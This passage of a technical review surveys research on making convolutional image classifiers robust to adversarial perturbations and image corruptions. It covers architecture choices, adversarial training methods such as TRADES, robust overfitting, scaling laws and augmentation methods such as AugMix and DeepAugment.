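The formula omits the last stage because earlier work found that shrinking it improves robustness. That work attributed the improvement to a lower Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input.

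Peng and colleagues trained networks with randomly chosen depths and widths, and the most robust ones had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. This ratio is the number of channels divided by the number of blocks, averaged over the first three stages. ResNet-50 has 3, 4 and 6 blocks in those stages, with 64, 128 and 256 channels, so its ratio is 32. They then rebuilt ResNet-50 with a ratio of 9, using 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks and 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels in its four stages. Accuracy under PGD attack rose by 3.3 points, and the parameter count barely changed. Networks with a ratio near zero trained unstably and were less robust.

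This helps explain why using ConvNeXt's number of blocks per stage improved the robustness of Croce and Hein's ResNet-50 so little. Using 3, 3 and 9 blocks with the same channels gives a ratio of 31, almost the same as before. But ConvNeXt-T has a ratio of about 46 and was still far more robust than a ResNet-50 with similar training, so the range is a useful guide for ResNets but not a requirement for every CNN.

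Peng and colleagues then added a better stem, SiLU and squeeze-and-excitation blocks to this rebuilt network. A squeeze-and-excitation block averages each channel to one number, and a small network uses these numbers to scale each channel up or down. Together with the changes to depth and width, these additions raised accuracy under PGD from 30.6% to 39.7%. Depth and width contributed 3.3 points, the stem 1.0, squeeze-and-excitation 1.5 and SiLU 3.2. Peng and colleagues trained every version three times, and the standard deviations were at most 0.3 points, so these gains are more certain than the small ones in Croce and Hein's tables.

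Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduced robustness. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the reduction ratio, which sets how small the extra network in each block is. But in their own tests on wide ResNets, the blocks reduced robustness only at ratios above 32, and the earlier work used 16, so part of the disagreement remains unexplained.

They also trained larger networks with a slower, more thorough form of adversarial training. The results under AutoAttack at 4/255 show how poorly parameter count alone predicts robustness:

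| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 67.1 | 39.8 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 | 69.3 | 42.0 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 | 70.2 | 44.1 |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 46 | 71.9 | 46.3 |
| Redesigned WRN-101-2 | 104 | 73.4 | 48.9 |

The redesigned ResNet-50 beats a standard network with almost five times as many parameters. Likewise, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T reached 50.2%, compared with 48.9% for an earlier CNN with 3.6 times as many parameters, though Singh and colleagues also used a better training recipe.

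Among networks of the same kind, robust accuracy still rises with each increase in size, as each half of the table shows. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ConvNeXts with the convolutional stem reached 47.5%, 52.4% and 54.4% with 29, 50 and 89 million parameters respectively, all after 50 passes.

The benefit of a larger network depends on the training data. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, growing a WideResNet from 37 to 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 48.5% to 50.2%. With a million extra images from a generative model, the same growth raised it by 3.4 points, from 61.7% to 65.0%. A better design also helped less on CIFAR-10, usually adding 1 to 3 points. When Peng and colleagues trained the largest network with 50 million generated images, their redesign added only 0.4 points.

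### Do the same choices help with corruptions?

Croce and Hein, Singh and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all measured robustness to adversarial attacks, not to noise, blur or weather. The closest evidence on those corruptions comes from the redesigned ResNet that matched a transformer on ImageNet-C. Its changes included a patch stem and fewer activation layers.

The patch stem may therefore improve robustness to both corruptions and l2 attacks, but its designers changed several things at once, so it isn't certain that the stem helped with corruptions. Removing activations may trade robustness to attacks for robustness to corruptions, since it lowered accuracy under l∞ attacks. Blurring before downsampling helped slightly with corruptions on its own.

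### Feedback and random variation

Some researchers look to the brain for better designs. In an ordinary CNN, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, but the visual cortex also has many connections from later areas back to earlier ones. In *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models*, Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2025) tested whether such feedback makes a CNN more robust.

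Their networks had three convolutional layers and processed each CIFAR-10 image for ten steps. At each step, every layer also received its own previous output. Half of the networks had an extra connection from the last layer back to the first. The others had more channels instead, so both kinds had about 1.6 million parameters. The researchers trained each kind with and without dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at every training step. They trained ten copies of each of the four versions, because networks with different starting weights can behave differently.

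All four versions were about 70% accurate on clean images. Under Gaussian noise, feedback alone made the networks slightly worse, but networks with both feedback and dropout were the most robust. Against strong adversarial perturbations, feedback helped somewhat even without dropout, and the combination again did best. *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) reports that the later journal version added tests on CIFAR-100.

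Greco and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. They estimated the number of independent directions in which the first layer's activity varied. With both dropout and feedback, this number fell when the feedback was combined with the incoming signal, for clean, noisy and perturbed images. Without dropout, it fell only for noisy images. Feedback may therefore restrict the activity to patterns consistent with what the later layers have recognised, though the measurement doesn't prove that this caused the robustness.

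The adversarial test was weak. It used FGSM perturbations computed from the gradients of a separate two-layer CNN, not those of the networks under test. Attacking these networks directly with PGD or AutoAttack could give very different results, and accuracies from this test are not comparable with the ImageNet figures above.

Other work suggests that feedback can help without dropout. *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021) examined predictive coding networks, in which later layers predict the activity of earlier ones. Removing the feedback lowered accuracy under heavy noise, and feedback also helped against l∞ attacks. Greco and colleagues let their networks learn how to use the feedback, which may be why feedback did so little without dropout in their study.

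Recurrent CNNs, which reuse a layer's output at later steps, may owe some of their earlier robustness gains to extra computation. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks* reported in 2017 that they withstood noise and debris better than feedforward CNNs, though not clutter. But Greco and colleagues point out that the networks in that comparison differed in parameter count. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, a recurrent CNN and a feedforward one with a matching number of operations did about equally well on ImageNet-C after both had trained on strongly blurred images.

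Random variation can also help without feedback, especially if it has the right structure. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, worked with a small CNN and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing pictures:

1. Train the network on clean images.
2. Alter the images, for example with motion blur, and record how the activity of the second convolutional layer changes.
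3. Add random noise to that layer, with most variation in the directions that changed most.
4. Freeze the layers up to that point and retrain the later ones on clean images.

Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with this structured noise, 29% with equally strong unstructured noise, and 30% with no noise. Under a strong Auto-PGD attack, the corresponding accuracies were 55%, 24% and 0%.

Noise modelled on one gradient-based attack worked about as well against others, but noise modelled on one corruption rarely helped with another, so a designer would need to know which corruption to expect. More noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Structured noise had much less of an advantage over unstructured noise under the gradient-free Square Attack. Gradient masking may therefore explain some of the gains against attacks, which need a further check.

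## What does adversarial training achieve, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to about 75% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. But each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images. They are also less robust to other kinds of change than to the kind used in training.

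### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the average loss after the worst allowed change:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, one training step went like this:

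1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image to raise the loss.
3. Compute how the loss on the perturbed images depends on each weight.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, then throw the perturbed images away.

A network's vulnerabilities change whenever its weights do, so old perturbations soon become less effective and training must keep generating new ones. This accounts for most of the extra computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as one without it.

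Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because following the gradient at the worst δ also lowers the maximum. A CNN with ReLUs isn't smooth, and PGD only approximates the worst δ, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. In practice the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

Mądry and colleagues also tried to save computation by training on FGSM's single large step. The networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though the same networks could learn to classify clean images. A robust network has to classify a whole neighbourhood around each image correctly, which takes a more complicated boundary between the classes. Even their wide ResNet was less accurate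 on clean images after adversarial training, at 87.3% compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into two parts. Some images it gets wrong without any perturbation. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

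L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any change in the network's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) scales the second term. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the gradient is zero at the clean image, where the two outputs are identical.

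Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy, in per cent:

| β | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Each additional point of robustness requires a larger sacrifice of clean accuracy as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 15, while raising it from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 2.4. On the much easier MNIST digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

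With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Most of this improvement depended on when training stopped, rather than on the loss function.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged adversarial training can make networks less robust on test images, whereas ordinary networks can usually train for a very long time without getting worse on test images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the size of the weight adjustments drops sharply after 100 passes through the data. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after that drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept improving. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up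 to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

TRADES overfits too. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end of training. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, and plain adversarial training did equally well when stopped at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues chose these checkpoints using the test set, which slightly inflates their accuracy, but this effect is far too small to explain a difference of 8 points.

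They tried many other remedies, including smoother training schedules, penalties on large weights and data augmentation, but none alone clearly beat stopping training early. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception, as it gave better networks at some checkpoints but made the results fluctuate.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the decline in robust test accuracy to training images that the network can't learn to classify robustly and memorises instead. It supports this with a test in which those images were given random labels. The network still fitted nearly all of them under attack, and its robust test accuracy declined in the same way as before. Randomising the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that wrong labels on hard examples have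 little effect on robust accuracy.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers another explanation, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Networks use many such features when they are most robust. Later in training, they replace them with features specific to one class, which lowers the training loss further. This would explain why soft labels reduce overfitting, since detecting wheels helps a network match a label such as "80% truck, 15% car". The two explanations are compatible, because a network might drop shared features in order to fit the last few difficult images.

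### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2023 the best result was 70.7%, from a WideResNet with 267 million parameters, and a modified architecture raised that to 71.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% in 2024. The current record is 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, from a WRN-94-16 that uses MeanSparse, a method applied after training. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that this network was still at the top of RobustBench in July 2026, when the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

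More data probably made the largest difference. A network can easily memorise CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The second term of TRADES needs no labels, so training could also use unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which an ordinary network first labels the extra images. Later researchers produced new images with generative models. In the WideResNet results described earlier, networks trained with a million generated images were 13 to 15 points more robust than equally large ones trained without them. Making the network seven times larger made far less difference. The training recipes may also have differed, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

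Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects more systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and used seven generator settings to vary the quality of the images. For a network with N parameters and D training images, they fitted the loss with

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where B and E depend on image quality. E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. It was 0.56 for one of the better generators, and the formula predicts 0.48 for a perfect one. So better images help even when there is no shortage of them.

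Network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, according to the fitted formula. The 2023 record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their 73.7% result came from a larger network and 500 million training samples, about one in eight of them drawn from the real CIFAR-10 images. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

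The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network used, which they estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then available. This prediction extrapolates very far beyond the data and assumes WideResNets and this training method. It is good evidence that scaling up alone won't solve the problem, but it doesn't set a limit on better methods.

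### Images that people get wrong too

Robust accuracy may stop at about 90% because people also misclassify some attacked images. Three researchers on Bartoldson and colleagues' team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified, and got about 64% right on average. If people would also get right every image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

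GPT-4 and three other judges classed 727 of the images as invalid, meaning that the picture no longer clearly showed its labelled class. Some had become unrecognisable. In others the attack had changed what the picture showed, so that a horse, for example, looked like a different animal. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

Three judges from the research team are too few to estimate the limit of human accuracy precisely. The attack also targeted the network, not the judges, so the 90.5% doesn't measure how well people would do against images made to fool them. But the finding undermines the usual description of 8/255 as too small to matter to a person, because on a 32 × 32 image, a perturbation that fools a robust network can change what the picture shows.

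### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. Accuracies are mean percentages, and the last two columns give the average loss in percentage points compared with a standard model with a matching architecture. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

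| Benchmark | Models | Clean | Robust | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

For 94 models, Bunzel found no published result for the exact architecture and used one for a related architecture. This substitution matters most on CIFAR-100. The baselines also come from different papers with different training recipes. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained on millions of generated images that their standard counterparts aren't trained on, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy they lose through adversarial training.

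The averages include many old models, and the best ones do better. The record holder classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, only about 2 points below published figures for ordinary WideResNets. The best standard model of any kind reaches 99.5%, which means it makes 5 mistakes per 1,000 clean images, compared with 64 for the record holder. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a robust network has to weigh those extra mistakes against protection from attacks that may not happen.

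### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used an invented dataset to argue in 2018 that robustness may be at odds with accuracy. Each example has one strong feature, which usually matches the class, and many weak ones, each only slightly correlated with the class. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, plus random noise of standard deviation 1. Any single weak feature is nearly useless, but their average identifies the class 99.9% of the time.

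An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 turns each +0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature remains predictive under this attack. A robust classifier therefore has to ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. No amount of training data changes this, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is in the data distribution itself.

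Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, objected that real image classes don't overlap in this way. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in the l∞ norm, or about 54 brightness steps, while the usual attack can change a pixel by at most 8. A dataset of house numbers, MNIST and a subset of ImageNet also had gaps several times the usual attack limit, after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

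If classes are that far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns each image to the nearest class. A dog picture moved by 8 steps is at most 8 steps from the dogs but still at least 46 from every cat.

Yang and colleagues accept that their result shows only that a robust classifier exists. That classifier depends on the distance from an image to the class of all possible dogs, including ones nobody has photographed. If distances are measured only to the training images, a new dog may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to some cat. Yang and colleagues see generalisation as the practical problem. The robust training methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and adding dropout narrowed the gaps. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses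 the amount of training data.

Results on CIFAR-10 mostly support Yang and colleagues. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy rose by about 30 points, and the clean accuracy of those networks also rose, from 87% to 94%. This could not have happened if every gain in robust accuracy required a fixed loss of clean accuracy. But for any given network and dataset, making the network more robust does lower its clean accuracy, as the TRADES table shows. Patterns that people can't see, like those in the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, help networks classify clean images, and a robust network has to ignore many of them.

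Neither side considered the complication that the invalid images add. Two photographs can be 54 steps apart, yet a change of only 8 steps can make a person see a different animal. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier would keep the original label for the changed image and score 100%, but people would consider that label wrong.

### Other norms, corruptions and new places

Training a model against l∞ perturbations gives some protection against other norms, but much less than one would expect from its l∞ accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained a standard ConvNeXt-T on ImageNet at an l∞ budget of 4/255 for 300 epochs. It kept 48.6% accuracy under l∞ attacks, 38.0% under l2 attacks with a budget of 2, and 14.9% under l1 attacks with a budget of 75. Heavy data augmentation had raised its accuracy by 4.9 points under l∞ attacks but lowered it by 4.3 under l2 and 4.0 under l1, so tuning for one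 norm can reduce robustness to another. Training against several norms at once helps, but lowers accuracy against each. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under three norms, also argues that testing under a single norm hides the worst failures.

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training, like training with noise, improves performance on corruptions that affect fine detail but reduces it on low-frequency ones such as fog. The overall gain on corruptions was large for most of the small medical datasets described earlier.

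On photographs from a new source there is little sign of a benefit, as the near-zero correlation in Taori and colleagues' collection suggested.

Adversarial training can make a network depend more on misleading cues. Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in its training set are photographed over water. The pixel differences between the birds may be subtle, while those between lake and forest are large. An attacker limited to small pixel changes can hide the differences between the birds but not those between the backgrounds. Training against this attacker therefore encourages the network to rely on the background, so it will do worse on a photo of a duck in a forest.

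Mazda Moayeri and colleagues described this conflict in 2022. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports their finding that training against l1 or l2 perturbations increased reliance on the misleading feature, and that l∞ training did so when this feature had a larger scale than the real one. Wang and colleagues then looked for exceptions. They modelled each example as one real feature and one misleading feature, both with Gaussian noise, and varied how easy each was to separate and how often the misleading one matched the label. To simplify the mathematics, they trained a linear classifier on clean data, perturbed the data against it once, and trained a second classifier on the result.

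When the misleading feature was easier to learn and nearly always matched the label in training, l2 and l∞ perturbations could both make the second classifier less accurate on balanced test data. But when the misleading feature matched the label only moderately often, l∞ perturbations improved accuracy over a broad range of settings. They could also improve accuracy when the misleading feature was very strongly correlated with the label, as long as the real feature was easier to learn. Standard adversarial training of the linear classifier gave similar results.

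These experiments all used artificial data with two numbers per example, so they don't show how often either case arises in a CNN. Nobody knows how to measure how separable the two kinds of feature are in real photographs. Robust accuracy won't reveal the problem, so a robust network needs testing on data where the suspected clue fails.

### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

Adversarial training makes networks ignore many changes that people also ignore. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also teaches networks human-like categories, using images on which robust networks disagree.

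Researchers used two CNNs, a ResNet-101 and a large ConvNeXt, and two transformers, all trained on ImageNet against l∞ perturbations of 4/255. For each pair of networks, they chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until one network classified the image as a lion and the other as a race car, both with high confidence. The resulting 1,008 images looked odd but contained object-like shapes. Sixty people, ten per image, chose between the two classes with no time limit.

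Each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made with that network. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images weren't simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks matched their choice near 50% of the time.

The average over the four networks has to be 50% under this design, because the two networks give opposite answers on each image and exactly one of them matches any given person. Individual networks could still have scored higher or lower. If one of them had shared people's categories, its expected score would have been about 86%, according to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, but none came close. When the researchers also took confidence into account, the two CNNs showed a weak match with people and the transformers showed no clear one.

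Seventeen other robust networks from RobustBench are a fairer test, because the search hadn't targeted them. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people noticeably more.

These results are compatible with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a tiny distance of real photographs, and the generated images may be far from any photograph. The study compared robust networks only with people and with each other, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brought them closer to human categories than ordinary training would have. Earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggests that it does. When shown images made so that a robust and an ordinary network disagreed, people tended to agree with the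 robust one.

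## What do augmentation, pre-training and adaptation at test time achieve?

These methods can make a CNN much more accurate on corrupted or unfamiliar images, and they usually reduce accuracy on clean images less than adversarial training does. Combining two augmentation methods cut a ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C from 58% to 41%. The gains are smaller when the test images are unlike anything in the training data, and adaptation at test time can make a network less accurate if it adapts to an unsuitable mix of images.

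### AugMix, step by step

Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. Applying many alterations in a row gives variety, but it can leave little of the original picture. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, avoided this by blending several lightly altered copies:

1. Build three chains, each with one to three random operations, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of brightness levels.
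2. Run the image through each chain and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered image.
5. Compute the network's class probabilities for the original (p₀) and the two altered images (p₁ and p₂).

The training loss is

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

The first term rewards the correct label on the original. The second is a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which penalises the network for giving the three versions different probabilities. With M as the average of the three, it is

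JS = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL(p‖M) = Σ p log(p/M), summed over the classes. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and the first altered image, but 0.3 for the second, with "cat" as the only other class. Then M is 0.7 for "dog" and JS is about 0.19. If all three agreed, it would be zero.

AugMix excludes noise, blur, contrast and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C. It still lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. Adding stylised images lowered mCE further, to 64.9, but raised clean error to 25.2%.

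On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a WideResNet's error was 26.9% with ordinary training and 17.0% with a single random chain of alterations per image. Adding only the consistency loss reduced the error to 14.7%, adding only the blending reduced it to 13.1%, and the full method, which uses both, reduced it to 11.2%. So most of the gain came from the variety of the alterations.

### Noise and scrambled networks

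Training with plain Gaussian noise can compete with methods such as AugMix if the noise level is right. Rusak and colleagues found that a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is very heavy noise, worked best for fine-tuning a ResNet-50. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed. AugMix reached 48.3% in the same comparison. But ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, which gives noise training an advantage. On the twelve corruptions that aren't noise, AugMix scored higher, at 50.4% compared with 47.1%.

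They then replaced the fixed noise with a small generator network trained against the classifier to produce the noise that most increased its errors. The generator could change the noise's distribution but couldn't tailor a pattern to each image the way an adversarial attack does. A version that also allowed neighbouring pixels to vary together reached 50.4% accuracy on the whole benchmark. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy, and one adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached only 29.1%.

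DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, creates varied training images using two existing networks, one that compresses images and one that sharpens them. As an image passes through a network, the method randomly alters the network, for example by zeroing some weights or reversing their signs. The output still shows the same object, but with strange colours and textures. The classifier trains on these distorted images together with the clean ones.

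DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. The combination was also the best method tested on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, which is evidence that gains on artificial corruptions can carry over to real ones. Augmentation doesn't help with every shift. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs of North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones. With DeepAugment the error on French shopfronts was 59.1%, and with AugMix it was 55.4%.

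### Do the gains carry over to other corruptions?

Leaving the test corruptions out of the training operations doesn't guarantee that the test is unfamiliar. AugMix blends shifted copies of an image, for example, and the result looks a lot like motion blur. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this kind of resemblance. They described each alteration t by the average change it causes in a trained network's last hidden layer, f(t). The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

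distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) ‖

where a runs over 100,000 random alterations from the method and c over random versions of the corruption. The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In one test, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

One study trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training images to the corrupted images was above 0.6, so networks did better on corruptions that resembled their training images. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

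They also built a new benchmark, ImageNet-C̄. From 30 candidate corruptions, they chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would find both benchmarks about equally hard. Average error, in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Gaussian noise in a random square | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Learned noise (Rusak and colleagues) | 48.8 | 53.9 |
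| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new corruptions, while adding noise in squares kept an eighth. Even the best combination cut the error by only about 2 points on "inverse sparkles", compared with 31 points on single-frequency noise. Five networks that owed their robustness mainly to more data or a different architecture showed no consistent loss, so the new benchmark isn't simply harder. A score on ImageNet-C alone therefore overstates how well an augmented network will handle an unknown corruption, though varied augmentation does give some general protection.

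### Newer training methods for CNNs

Newborn babies see only blurred shapes, and their vision sharpens over months. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) similarly trained CNNs on blurred images before sharp ones. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on strongly blurred images for 13 passes, with milder blur added for the next 27. The remaining 160 passes used mostly sharp images, but a fifth were still blurred because the network otherwise forgot what it had learned.

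Average error on corrupted images fell from 24.6% to 17.6%, while clean error rose from 5.4% to 6.6%. The developmental order contributed little, since blurring a random 20% of the images throughout training gave similar errors of 18.0% on corrupted images and 6.2% on clean ones. The increase in clean error was greater on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell by 2.8 points on corrupted images but rose by 5.0 points on clean ones.

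Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, repair a trained network by correcting where it looks. A class activation map shows which parts of an image support a class:

M_c = Σ w_k · f_k

Here f_k is channel k of the last convolutional layer and w_k is the weight that connects it to class c. Corruption often moves or breaks up the bright areas of this map. The method alternates between two stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers until the maps for clean and corrupted images both match the original network's map for the clean image. The second trains on both kinds of image with their labels to recover accuracy.

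On CIFAR-10-C, AR2 had an mCE of 30.4, compared with 42.5 for AugMix, but the comparison is unfair. AR2 trains a separate network for each corruption, using images with that corruption, whereas AugMix trains one network on none of them. Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that CNNs do very well on a distortion they were trained on. AR2 could be useful when the exact corruption is known in advance, such as a specific camera fault, but this result isn't evidence of robustness to unforeseen corruptions.

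*Suppress and Diversify* works on individual channels. For each one, it measures how much corruption changes the channel's output relative to the change in the image:

D = ‖z − ẑ‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

where z and ẑ are the outputs for the clean image x and its corrupted copy h(x). When the researchers kept only the steadier half of a ResNet-18's first-layer channels and retrained a final classifier on clean images, the network lost less accuracy under corruption than with the other half. That test changes the suspected cause directly, so it is better evidence than a correlation.

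The method identifies steady channels between passes through the training data. It keeps the steadiest half of the selected group and replaces the rest with altered copies, made by shuffling the input channels of their filters and then flipping or transposing them. A ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 72.4 on ImageNet-C but only from 79.4 to 78.2 on ImageNet-C̄, and clean accuracy dropped 1.2 points. For a network already trained with AugMix, mCE fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄. Mintun and colleagues' warning therefore still applies to methods published five years later.

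### More data, larger networks and higher resolution

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) used a fixed recipe to pre-train ResNets on different amounts of data, from 1 to 13 million images from the larger ImageNet. They then fine-tuned the networks on the usual 1,000 classes and tested them on shifted images.

Training a large ResNet on 13 million images instead of 1 million, with ten times as many steps, removed 20 to 30% of the errors on most of the shifted test sets, so an error rate of 50% would fall to 35 to 40%. Data and training time have to grow together, because very long training on the smaller sets made the networks worse. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a much larger ResNet removed another 5 to 20% of the errors, and the benefit generally grew with the amount of training data.

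To find out what the networks learned from the extra data, Djolonga and colleagues pasted 614 cut-out objects onto plain natural backgrounds and varied one property at a time. With more pre-training, accuracy depended less on the object's position, size and rotation.

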